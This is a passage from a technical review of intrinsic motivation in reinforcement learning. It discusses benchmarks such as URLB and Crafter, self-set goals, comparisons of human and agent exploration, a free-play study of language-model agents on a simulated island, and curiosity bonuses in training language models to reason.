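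Choosing a drive such as curiosity also means guessing what an agent's environments will have in common. Suppose a robot that seeks new places later succeeds at 40% of tasks near its starting point and 80% of tasks far away. Another robot, which keeps practising with nearby objects, succeeds at 90% of the near tasks and 20% of the far ones. The first robot does better overall only if more than about 45% of the tasks are far away.

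### Is a task reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton took the opposing position in *Reward is Enough* (2021), proposing that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could develop general intelligence. A squirrel that needs food, for example, has to recognise nuts, climb trees and remember where it hid its supplies. On this view, abilities develop because they help earn the reward, so curiosity would need no separate reward. Csaky's *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) places the paper among broader arguments for the generality of reward-driven optimisation.

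One reply is that a reward can make an ability useful without helping an agent acquire it. The combination lock rewards the right sequence, but an agent choosing at random will almost never find it. The agents in the grid needed water in order to eat, yet those with only a simple reward for avoiding hunger learned poorly. A defender could answer that neither world is rich. A real squirrel finds some nuts on the ground before it needs to climb, so its first successes prepare it for harder tasks.

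This answer is plausible, but it depends largely on the environment. If nuts lay everywhere, the squirrel would have little use for memory, however strongly it wanted food. A designer relying on one task reward must therefore find or build a world in which earning that reward requires many different abilities, in an order the agent can manage.

Data collected for one reward may also be of little use for another. An agent that has learned to walk straight to food has no reason to look behind other doors, and may know nothing about what is there when its task changes. Jin and colleagues likewise expect exploration for one reward to be inefficient when the agent must prepare for all rewards.

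Singh co-wrote both *Reward is Enough* and the work on optimal rewards, and the two are compatible. Fitness in the grid is a single number, and the best thirst penalty is useful only because it raises that number. The two works differ on whether a limited agent should learn from that number directly. *Reward is Enough* proposes a hypothesis without proving it, so it leaves open how much time and data such an agent would need.

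### Pressure to sense and do more

Csaky argues that curiosity could broaden an agent's abilities by making its own limitations costly. His proposed agent earns a reward for learning progress, r_t, and pays for the resources it uses. Its net reward at each step is

r_t − λ_O·C_O − λ_E·C_E − λ_C·C_C − λ_M·C_M

The four costs C are for observing, acting, computing and maintaining memory, and each λ is the weight on one cost. If the agent can also improve its sensors, tools or memory, Csaky expects it to spend resources on whatever most limits its future learning.

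Suppose a robot makes 2 bits of learning progress per hour with its present camera and would make 3 with a sharper one. If the new camera costs the equivalent of 30 bits of progress, the extra bit per hour covers that cost after 30 hours, so a robot that plans only 10 hours ahead would keep the old camera. The pressure to upgrade therefore depends on how far ahead the agent plans, what upgrades cost and whether it can obtain them.

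Csaky also expects learning progress and useful control to rise together across many tasks, though not all. It would count against both ideas if an agent predicted better but gained no control on important tasks. Another result against them would be an agent that never acquires better sensors despite clear benefits, or keeps acquiring them however many resources they use. As a first test, he proposes a grid world where the agent chooses at each step between observing, acting and thinking, each of which uses resources. The paper is a working draft with no experimental results, so it offers a testable hypothesis but no evidence yet that curiosity expands abilities.

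Another of Csaky's hypotheses would weaken the case for a separate curiosity reward. He suggests that an agent would face pressure to predict better anyway if it had to keep operating with poor sensors, and if acting, remembering and changing its behaviour all used up resources, because prediction reduces that use. That would bring his position closer to *Reward is Enough*, since a demanding environment would again explain much of the agent's capability.

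Intrinsic rewards alone may not keep an agent developing, because an agent that maximises empowerment can settle wherever it already has many options. Belikov proposes combining several intrinsic rewards and limiting resources such as energy, so that the agent can't stay in one place indefinitely. His planned experiment would test whether scarcity is enough to keep such an agent exploring.

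## Tests of agents trained without a task reward

Several experiments have measured how well agents learn new tasks after training without a task reward. The widest early comparison used the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which Laskin, Yarats and colleagues introduced in *URLB* (2021). Earlier studies had each used different tasks and learning algorithms, so nobody could tell how much of a result was due to intrinsic motivation.

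### Twelve tasks for three robots

The benchmark has three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot, and an arm with a three-fingered gripper. Each robot has four tasks. The walker must stand, walk, run and flip, for example, while the arm must reach four different targets. The test has two phases:

1. The agent practises with one robot for up to 2 million steps, earning only intrinsic reward.
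2. For each task, a copy of the agent continues from the trained networks and gets 100,000 steps of practice with that task's reward.

Laskin and colleagues express the final score as a percentage of the score the same learning algorithm reaches after training on the task itself for 2 million steps. They would consider the benchmark solved if scores came close to 100%.

They compared eight drives and changed only the intrinsic reward. Three were knowledge-based: ICM, RND and disagreement between models. Three were competence-based: DIAYN and two relatives called SMM and APS. The other two, APT and ProtoRL, were "data-based", meaning that they reward the agent for collecting varied experience. APT compares the features z of the current state with a random sample of earlier states and pays for distance from the nearest ones, z_j:

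r_int = Σ log₂ ‖z − z_j‖

If the three nearest states are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the reward is 3. If all three are at a distance of 1/2, the reward is −3. This resembles a novelty bonus, but the agent doesn't have to count visits or predict anything.

None of the eight drives solved the benchmark. The best reached 40–70% of the reference score. After 2 million steps of pre-training, the knowledge-based and data-based drives did about equally well overall, and the competence-based drives did worse. When agents received exact measurements of the robot's position and movement, those with no pre-training did about as well as those pre-trained with most of the drives. Pre-training helped more when agents worked from camera images.

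The table averages the published scores for four tasks per robot, using camera images and 2 million steps of pre-training.

| Drive | Type | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | – | 119 | 224 |
| ICM | Knowledge | 251 | 325 |
| Disagreement | Knowledge | 367 | 197 |
| RND | Knowledge | 281 | 381 |
| APT | Data | 61 | 163 |
| ProtoRL | Data | 269 | 191 |
| SMM | Competence | 55 | 190 |
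| DIAYN | Competence | 147 | 266 |
| APS | Competence | 69 | 208 |

Only ICM, RND and DIAYN did better than no pre-training with both robots, and DIAYN's lead was small. Disagreement was the best drive for the walker but slightly worse than no pre-training for the four-legged robot. APT was one of the two leading drives when agents received exact measurements, but with images it made both robots perform worse. The type of drive is therefore only a rough guide to how well it will work.

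The ranking also depends on the length of pre-training. After just 100,000 steps with exact measurements, APS scored highest on all four tasks for the four-legged robot. It scored 664 on walking, compared with 229 without pre-training.

Laskin and colleagues examined 18 combinations of drive type, robot and input type, and in nine of them longer pre-training either failed to improve the agent or made it worse. With images as input, RND's average for the walker rose from 204 after 100,000 steps to 281 after 2 million, while ProtoRL's went from 275 to 269. They see this as potentially the biggest drawback of the methods. They suggest that better ways of adapting to a task might solve part of the problem, since the agent currently just continues from its latest networks.

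They also suggest why skill discovery had weak results. Earlier tests often used simulations that ended when the robot fell over, which gave the agent an indirect signal to stay upright. Episodes in this benchmark have a fixed length, so they give no such signal. With few skill codes available, the easiest behaviours for a classifier to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the precaution Burda and colleagues took when they hid the end of each game from their curious agents.

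### What the benchmark leaves out

The pre-trained agents had far more experience than the agents trained from scratch. Pre-training took 2 million steps, or 500,000 for each of the four tasks, and the second phase added 100,000 per task. To match that total, the agents trained from scratch would need 600,000 steps per task instead of 100,000. Laskin and colleagues justify the difference by assuming that practice without reward is unlimited. That is reasonable for a fast simulator in which only the rewards are hard to obtain, but not for a physical robot that wears out.

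The comparison also has no agent that acted at random during the first phase. Such an agent could have learned to interpret camera images without any drive, and this skill may account for some of the benefit. No agent learned one task, such as walking, before trying another, such as flipping, so the benchmark can show whether a drive helps an agent learn, but not whether it helps more than an earlier task reward would.

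*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal results, close to the reference scores, for a method that uses a learned world model and camera images. According to the paper, the environment is almost identical in the two phases, which makes it easier for such a method to learn how it works. Pre-training still helped in a second test with visual differences and other disturbances. These results are good evidence that an agent can use what it learned about a robot to do new tasks with the same robot, but they don't show that it can handle unfamiliar objects or rules.

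### Goals the agent sets itself

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* tests this wider kind of transfer in XLand-MiniGrid, a large collection of small grid worlds. Each world has several rooms, objects, a goal, and rules about what happens when objects meet. In the harder sets, the agent may have to trigger one or two rules before it can achieve the goal, and other rules lead to dead ends. The agent sees only 25 cells at a time and must discover the goal from its rewards. Each set contains a million combinations of goals, rules and objects, of which 100,000 are reserved for testing.

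The method, ULEE, lets the agent practise on goals of its own. In each new world it works as follows:

1. A search policy explores the world and earns reward for finding states that would make difficult goals.
2. A second network predicts how often the main policy would fail at each candidate goal, even after some practice.
3. ULEE picks a goal at random from those with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%.
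4. The main policy attempts the goal over several episodes while remembering the earlier ones, and its success in the last episodes helps to train the second network.

Only ULEE's main policy is tested. After 20 episodes in unseen worlds, it had reached more than twice as many goals as a random policy or one pre-trained with DIAYN. Its average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes, without any change to its weights. ULEE also kept improving through 5 billion steps of pre-training, while DIAYN improved at first and then stagnated or declined.

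ULEE still failed most of the hard tasks. In two of the three sets, it earned no return on 60% of the tasks after its 30 episodes. Agents then practiced with task rewards for up to a billion steps on a fixed group of 2,048 tasks. In the two harder sets, ULEE solved the most tasks but fewer than 80%, and the other methods left at least 40% unsolved.

The researcher's definition of a goal also had a large effect. In one version, a goal was a count of how many objects of each kind were in the world. In the other, it was the agent's position and the exact arrangement of the grid. After pre-training with each version, the agents tried tasks from the older MiniGrid collection, with these average returns:

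| Task | Random | DIAYN, counts | DIAYN, arrangement | ULEE, counts | ULEE, arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross an empty room | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Cross an empty room from a random start | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Changing ULEE's definition of a goal from counts of objects to their exact arrangement lowered its return for unlocking a door from 0.75 to 0.02. The same change more than doubled its return for crossing an empty room, although those results varied widely across the four runs. A plausible reason is that an agent can change the number of objects only by acting on them, but can change the arrangement just by moving. As in the ant tests of Ji and colleagues, a design choice favoured one kind of skill over another.

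Two other recent papers support pre-training on a smaller scale. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) reports that an agent pre-trained on a form of empowerment adapted faster to various later tasks. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) compares its own method with RND, APT and others, including in a simple two-room world. It argues that the effort of pre-training is spread over all the tasks that follow. For example, if pre-training takes a million steps and saves 50,000 on each task, the steps saved equal the steps used after 20 tasks.

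### Twenty-two achievements in Crafter

Hafner introduced the game Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) to test many abilities in a single world, without the computation needed to train agents on dozens of separate games. A player must find food and water, sleep safely, fight and make tools. The map is new in every episode, so the agent can't memorise a route. Some of the 22 achievements are independent, while others form long chains. Collecting a diamond, for instance, requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron.

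The overall score favours breadth. If s_i is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i, the score is

S = exp[(1/22)·Σ ln(1 + s_i)] − 1

An agent that unlocks the same single achievement in every episode scores 0.23%, while one that unlocks each of the 22 achievements in about 4.5% of episodes scores 4.5%, although both average one achievement per episode. Raising the success rate for collecting a diamond from 0% to 1% adds about 13 times as much to the sum in the formula as raising the rate for collecting wood from 90% to 95%.

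Hafner gave each agent a million steps, with images as its only input. Agents with a task reward earned 1 point the first time they unlocked each achievement in an episode, plus or minus 0.1 for each health point regained or lost.

| Player | Reward | Score | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Instructions and practice | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | Task | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO | Task | 4.6% | 4.2 |
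| Rainbow | Task | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore | Intrinsic | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| RND | Intrinsic | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random actions | None | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The most useful comparison is between DreamerV2, which learns a world model and trains its policy inside it, and Plan2Explore, which Hafner built on top of DreamerV2 with the same settings. The two therefore differ mainly in their reward. DreamerV2 made a wooden pickaxe in 59.6% of episodes and collected stone in 42.7%, while Plan2Explore made the pickaxe in 3.3% and collected stone in 0.5%.

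The intrinsically motivated agents learned some skills. RND drank water in 52.1% of episodes, compared with 9.3% for random actions, and placed a table in 16.7%, compared with 4.4%. But it woke up from sleep in only 7.8% of episodes, compared with 93.6% for random actions. An agent sees little that is new while it sleeps, which may be why RND avoided sleeping.

The five human experts had read the instructions and practised for several hours, but they unlocked all 22 achievements in only five of 100 games. Their score is useful for estimating the game's difficulty, but it does not measure what people do when nobody gives them a goal.

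These results are weak evidence about general capability, because the task reward is given for the same achievements that the score counts. DreamerV2 therefore trained directly on what the score measures, an advantage Plan2Explore did not have. If an agent had learned to trap zombies behind stone walls, only placing a stone would have counted toward its score. A test of breadth would need tasks outside the 22 achievements, such as keeping a cow alive through the night.

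After 50 million steps of training on the task reward, DreamerV2 also showed some behaviour outside the list. It dug tunnels, bridged lakes, shut itself in caves at night and sometimes defended plantations of saplings. Building a shelter helps an agent survive long enough to collect more points, so it is not a sign of an intrinsic drive.

Differences in training time also complicate comparisons with newer agents. DreamerV2 reached a return of 9.0 within a million steps. The empowerment agent of Ji and colleagues took a billion steps to unlock slightly fewer achievements per episode, though it never received the achievement reward and its input was numbers instead of images.

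### People and agents in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared agents in Crafter with people who had not been given a goal. Participants watched a short video about the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes without seeing a score. The researchers analysed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older. They removed five advanced actions from the game so the rest would fit on an ordinary controller, and made the days slightly longer.

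They trained 13 agents on each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent:

- NovelD, which pays for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, as measured by RND.
- APT, the data-based drive from the robot benchmark.
- A task reward for achievements and health, like the one Hafner used.

All of these agents used Rainbow as their learning algorithm. A fourth group acted at random, and no agent trained on empowerment.

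The researchers used five measures of exploration: the average share of achievements unlocked per episode, the share unlocked at least once over all episodes, how broadly each player had progressed through the tree of achievements, how deeply the player had progressed through it, and how much of the map the player visited.

Adults scored higher on average than the intrinsically motivated agents on all five measures, and higher than children on all but breadth. Agents with the task reward beat the intrinsically motivated agents on most measures. They did about as well as adults on the average share of achievements per episode, but that is the measure closest to their own reward. Agents needed over a hundred times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. People played at roughly five steps per second, so 20 minutes comes to about 6,000 steps, while a million steps would take almost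 56 hours.

People also began with knowledge that the agents lacked. They could recognise a tree and guess that it might provide wood, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. The comparison therefore can't show how much of people's advantage comes from better motivation.

### Entropy, information gain and empowerment in play

Lidayan and colleagues then asked whether successful players also had high values of three quantities from information theory. They first simplified the game by defining a state as what the player was facing, what the player carried, and any increase in health, food, water or energy. They also left out movement, so only attempts to affect the world counted.

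Entropy measured how varied a player's states were over the whole session, based on the share of recorded moments spent in each. A player who spent equal time in each of 64 states would have an entropy of 6 bits, and one who spent equal time in just two would have 1 bit.

For information gain, the researchers used a count of how often the player had tried each action in each state. The Nth try adds

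log₂[(N + 1)/N] bits

This is 1 bit for the first try, about 0.14 for the tenth and 0.014 for the hundredth. They averaged this quantity over all tries in an episode, then over all episodes.

The researchers estimated empowerment one action ahead, using the results that each player had seen, and added up the values for all states. If one action turns a tree into wood in the player's inventory and every other action changes nothing, that state contributes 1 bit. They treated actions the player had never tried as having unpredictable results, so those actions contributed little.

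People with higher entropy and empowerment tended to have higher achievement scores, but information gain showed no such relationship. Children had about as much information gain as adults, even though they unlocked fewer achievements. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent for variety (entropy) at first and for control (empowerment) later, though they did not train an agent this way.

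The result for information gain is weaker evidence about curiosity than it seems. The measure counts tries, which makes it closer to a novelty bonus than to a change in beliefs. It rises by the same amount whether or not the player learned anything, so pressing a useless button for the first time adds 1 bit, just like discovering how to make a pickaxe. Lidayan and colleagues explain the missing correlation in much the same way, noting that most actions in most states have no effect. A better measure might have shown a relationship.

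The two positive correlations partly result from how the measures are defined. A player's inventory is part of the state, so making a new tool leads to states that are new to the player. This tends to raise entropy, and it also raises total empowerment, which is a sum over states. Achievements could therefore raise both measures even if the player cared only about beating zombies.

Other differences between players could have the same effect. Someone who knows Minecraft will probably unlock more achievements and see more states than someone who quits after five minutes. These correlations therefore can't show that people were seeking entropy or empowerment.

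Agents trained with the task reward did better than NovelD agents on most exploration scores, even though the two groups had about the same entropy and empowerment. APT agents had the lowest entropy of the trained agents, although APT's reward is meant to increase entropy. That reward measures variety in features that a network learns, and those features may not match the states the researchers chose.

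People's choices would be better evidence of what they pursue. An experiment could let players choose between a cave full of unfamiliar sights and a workshop with familiar tools, with equal access to achievements in both. Lidayan and colleagues cite an earlier study that comes closer to such a test. In it, players of the game Little Alchemy preferred actions that gave them more options later.

They also recorded what participants said to themselves. Among ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often expressed a goal, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. The relationship was not significant among adults. The children's result fits the idea that setting goals helps exploration, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

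### Assigning very many tasks

The main alternative to practising without a task is practising on a very large number of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which trained this way in XLand 2.0, an extension of the 2021 3D environment XLand. Software generates each task by combining a world, a game with its own goal and sometimes other players. The tasks require different abilities, such as experimenting, using tools or dividing up work.

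AdA can attempt a task several times, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. It can therefore find out in the first attempt what two objects do when they touch, and use that knowledge in the second. It earns reward only while the goal is satisfied, so a failed experiment increases its reward only if it helps the agent reach the goal later. AdA was designed to adapt to a new task about as fast as a person does.

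The study tested AdA on tasks it had not seen in training, with only a few attempts at each. This tests general capability much more directly than scores in a single game do. But the training and test tasks came from the same environment, so the test covers new combinations, not every kind of novelty. Someone also had to design the task generator, including a way to check whether the agent had achieved each goal.

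ULEE's main policy learns in a similar way to AdA. However, AdA trains only on tasks from the generator and receives information about the goal and the rules, while ULEE makes up its own goals in training and has to work out the goal during the test. ULEE's paper did not compare the two agents directly.

The paper compared ULEE with the same general approach on a smaller scale. One agent trained from scratch on the assigned tasks in XLand-MiniGrid, while another started from ULEE's pre-trained policy and then trained on the same tasks. The paper tested both on the reserved tasks. The agent that started from ULEE had higher average returns throughout 5 billion steps of training and also did better on the harder tasks. In the one set where the paper compared practising with object counts to practising with exact arrangements, the choice made little difference by the end of training.

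This suggests that self-chosen goals can prepare an agent for assigned ones. But the pre-trained agent had more total experience, and ULEE's search policy adds another 25% to the steps used in pre-training. If pre-training takes 5 billion steps, the total is 6.25 billion before the agent starts its first assigned task. Showing that pre-training is a good use of those steps would require giving the rival agent the same number of extra steps on assigned tasks.

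The two approaches also overlap, because training an agent on millions of possible tasks still requires a way to choose among them. ULEE's paper says AdA's training follows a curriculum, and lists both XLand studies among those that adjust difficulty by selecting or changing the training environments. MAGELLAN chooses tasks according to learning progress, so it combines an intrinsic signal with extrinsic rewards.

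A third option is to train on rewards that nobody designed with a task in mind. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such methods "pseudo reward-free". They draw many random reward functions, which are meant to be varied enough to cover later tasks. For example, a program could give each cell in a grid of 100 a random reward, and an agent trained on thousands of such grids would have to learn to navigate. Random rewards are a poorer substitute for designed ones when useful behaviour takes many steps. In Crafter, assigning a random reward to each image would seldom lead an agent through all the stages of making an iron pickaxe.

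### Requirements for a fair comparison

A fair test of these approaches would give every agent the same total number of steps, including one that practised at random and one that used all its steps on the final tasks. This total would have to include every use of the simulator, such as ULEE's search for goals or the copies of Crafter that Ji and colleagues used.

The agents would also need comparable help from their designers. If the designer of an intrinsic reward chooses which features count, researchers could give the same information to the agent with assigned tasks, or repeat the test with several choices of features. They would have to fix the settings of each drive before seeing the final tasks. Laskin and colleagues tried a range of settings for each drive and kept those that performed best. If they measured performance on the later tasks, task rewards influenced the pre-training.

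People who designed neither the drives nor the training tasks should choose the final tasks. Some tasks could combine familiar rules in new ways, while others could require something that no task generator or achievement list contains. Evaluators should also report results after short and long practice. Suppose one agent solves 30% of tasks after 20 episodes and 40% after a million steps, while another goes from 10% to 70%. The first is better for a robot that must adapt within an hour, and the second is better for a factory that can train it for months.

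## Self-directed exploration by language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far knew nothing about their world when training began, but a language-model agent has learned from text about doors, ladders and keys before it takes its first action. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes such an agent as a program that runs a language model in a loop. At each step, the program gives the model the user's instructions, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, usually as a short piece of code. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the next input.

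This background knowledge can replace a great deal of trial and error. Suppose a task takes five correct steps and the agent has 20 possible actions at each. An agent choosing at random needs 3.2 million attempts on average. If a language model gives each correct action a probability of 1/2, the average falls to 32. But if one of the five steps is unusual and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the average rises to 16 million, which is worse than choosing at random.

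Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that this second case is a basic limit. They say language-model agents can combine and extend what people have written but can't go beyond it, because every action is a likely continuation of text. They accept that GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics but count this as extending a known pattern. They say nobody knows how to test effectively for the deeper kind of creativity, which makes their claim hard to refute.

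### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested what a language-model agent does when given no task. They placed 13 agents, each alone on its own copy of a simulated island, for 30 hours. All the agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and its highest point was called the Spire. The agents received the position and shape of everything as text, and could move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

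The agents received no reward, and their weights never changed. The first message was just "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and reset the island, keeping only the agent's own files. One file recorded past events and another held knowledge and techniques. Agents could also save programs they wrote.

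Eight of the 13 agents reached the Spire, and four built towers at least ten blocks high. Agents arranged cubes into letters, clocks and constellations, threw them through the ring as in basketball, and rolled the rock at them as in bowling. Agent 10 recorded a juggling run of 50 cycles, then noticed that the whole run had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw took to come down (about 2.6 seconds). It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

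Some of this activity was close to scientific work. Agent 9 found that a block thrown during a jump flew much higher than one thrown from the ground. It guessed that the block inherits the thrower's velocity and correctly predicted that a throw made while falling would be weaker. The researchers hadn't known about this effect, because another language model had added it while writing the simulator's code.

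The agents got the ideas of basketball and constellations from human culture, but they could not have learned from any text how this simulator handles a throw. An agent can therefore get its ideas about what to try from people and still discover facts that people didn't know. Franceschelli and Musolesi's limit, if it exists, would restrict what such an agent thinks of trying more than what it can learn from the results.

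### What the agents could do afterwards

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four tasks, with one hour and a fresh island for each. They compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 newcomers whose memory files contained only the original instructions.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, best result 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, best result 6 |
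| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this, and one newcomer did so during its hour and built five towers. If experience made no difference, a gap of eight agents to two, or a wider one, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

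Since the weights were the same in both groups, any advantage had to come from the files. Cloos and colleagues checked this by deleting every mention of one technique from an agent's notes and comparing five runs with and without it. Removing the rock technique from Agent 2's files cut its tower count from six to two but left its other three scores unchanged. Without its notes on throwing during a jump, Agent 1 took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. However, it put more objects on the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

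Notes could also make an agent worse. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this false note significantly raised its score for the tallest tower. Agent 12 had written that jumping was useless for climbing, marked this as "verified", and advised itself not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the later tests. In the tallest-tower task, two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any newcomer's.

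These deletions are good evidence that the skills were stored in the written notes, at least in the three agents the researchers selected. The five repeated runs show that the effect of each deletion is reliable for that agent's notes, but they don't show how often other agents would acquire similar notes.

### Was it the freedom or the practice?

The study reports no group that spent 30 hours on assigned practice, so it shows that experience of the island helped on three of the four tasks, but not that choosing one's own activities is better than following instructions. A third group could have spent those hours on other assigned tasks, such as sorting cubes or carrying the ring along a route. If that group had learned as much about the rock and jumping, the freedom to choose would have added nothing.

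The choice of tasks also favoured the experienced agents. Cloos and colleagues built the rock's special property into the island to see whether agents would find it, then set a task that depended on it. That is a reasonable test of discovery, but it is less informative about tasks that don't depend on anything hidden. Thirty hours of experience gave no advantage in the tallest-tower task, where a new agent could learn what it needed within the hour.

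The agents' curiosity was partly prescribed, because each had a character file describing it as a naturally curious agent that got bored easily and loved exploring. When Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter system prompt, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities, but with only five agents they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also compared only what the agents did on the island, not how they performed on the later tasks.

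These five agents still had the memory files, which encourage experiments by instructing the agent to mark each entry as verified or as a hypothesis and to note what would confirm or refute it. The automatic reply also kept the agents working. Before the researchers introduced hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. This curiosity needed regular outside prompting to persist, unlike a drive in the sense used so far.

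How widely the agents explored also varied with the model. With the character file in place, five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. Each model came with its own coding assistant, so the experiment can't separate the model's effect from the assistant's. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that every capable language model will explore this widely just because it has no task.

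### A curiosity bonus for reasoning

Intrinsic rewards can also enter a language model's training. Many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward r_i compares with the others:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation

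Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two correct answers out of eight earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct answers get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones get about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, just as an agent learns nothing if it never opens the combination lock. The model also tends to settle on a few familiar approaches early in training, which makes it less likely to find a new one.

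Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to correct this with a bonus. They first considered counting how often the model had produced similar answers, but when they converted answers into lists of numbers and grouped them, most fell into the same or neighbouring groups. They therefore used the model's own surprise at its answer, which takes four steps to turn into a reward:

1. The model writes an answer of T tokens, which are words or parts of words.
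2. The bonus B is the average surprisal of those tokens, −(1/T)·Σ log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give an average of 2 bits.
3. A cap limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward r, giving r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B).
4. The weight ω falls during training, so the bonus eventually disappears.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1, κ = 4 and α = 0.1. For an answer with a surprisal of 2 bits, the bonus raises these rewards to 1.2 and −0.8. For one with 0.5 bits, it raises them to 1.05 and −0.95. Unusual correct answers therefore earn a higher reward than predictable ones, and confident mistakes receive a lower one than hesitant mistakes. The bonus is capped at 0.25, so the reward for a wrong answer is always negative.

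Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The way the bonus faded strongly affected the result.

| Bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Fades in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Fades along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Stays strong, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

A constant bonus brought no improvement on average, so curiosity helped only when the bonus was temporary. The best result may also be slightly inflated, because the same scores were used to choose the best schedule and to report the method's improvement. On the two AIME competitions, which have 30 questions each, the 2.5-point gain is less than one extra question per competition.

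The bonus also made the model's confidence a better guide to whether an answer was right, which may be more useful than its first effect. Early in ordinary training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually vanished, whereas it persisted when the model was trained with the bonus.

### Rewarding new mistakes or new solutions

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that token-level bonuses don't distinguish unusual wording from meaningful exploration, so incoherent text can earn a high novelty score. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the agent can produce the unpredictable input itself.

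One remedy is to measure novelty over whole answers. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies RND this way in a method first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE. Checking every partial answer would be slow, because five answers of 253 to 701 tokens would require 2,434 inputs instead of five. It would also favour beginnings, which occur in every answer.

Only wrong answers receive this bonus, so the model still gets a signal on problems it never solves. Gao and colleagues add it after computing the advantages, because adding it earlier could make the advantage of a correct but familiar answer negative. In the puzzle Countdown-4, where a player combines four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.4%. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, it rose only from 80.8% to 82.5%. On AIME 2024, it rose from 30% (nine questions) to 36.7% (eleven).

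These results fit the idea that exploration helps most when rewards are rare. Gao and colleagues also report that the bonus made the answers more varied, but they measured variety with the same small network that produced the bonus. The model may have learned to score well on that network without finding many more ways to reason.

*ExTra* (2026) takes the opposite approach and rewards novelty only among correct answers, to avoid encouraging varied failures. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does the same, but measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so that the definition of "unusual" doesn't change during training. A bonus limited to correct answers is harder to earn with nonsense, but it doesn't help when every answer to a problem is wrong. *ExTra* therefore has a separate procedure for problems that the model almost never solves.

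It is still unclear how much any of this widens what a model can do. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* cites evidence that the original model can overtake its trained version when both get many attempts at each problem. In such cases, training made the model more reliable on some problems but removed approaches it needed for others. The paper's method trains separate explorer models with a bonus, then trains a student on their answers, so the student never learns to pursue the bonus. Every type of bonus tested with this method helped.

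An agent that searches for information gained less from a bonus for variety. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the agent retrieved paragraphs to answer questions and earned an extra reward of 0.1 whenever it found a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had found. With the bonus, it could answer four questions that the original model could not, but it could no longer answer three others. An agent rewarded only for correct answers had a larger net gain. The original model already tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per problem, so the bonus could add little variety.

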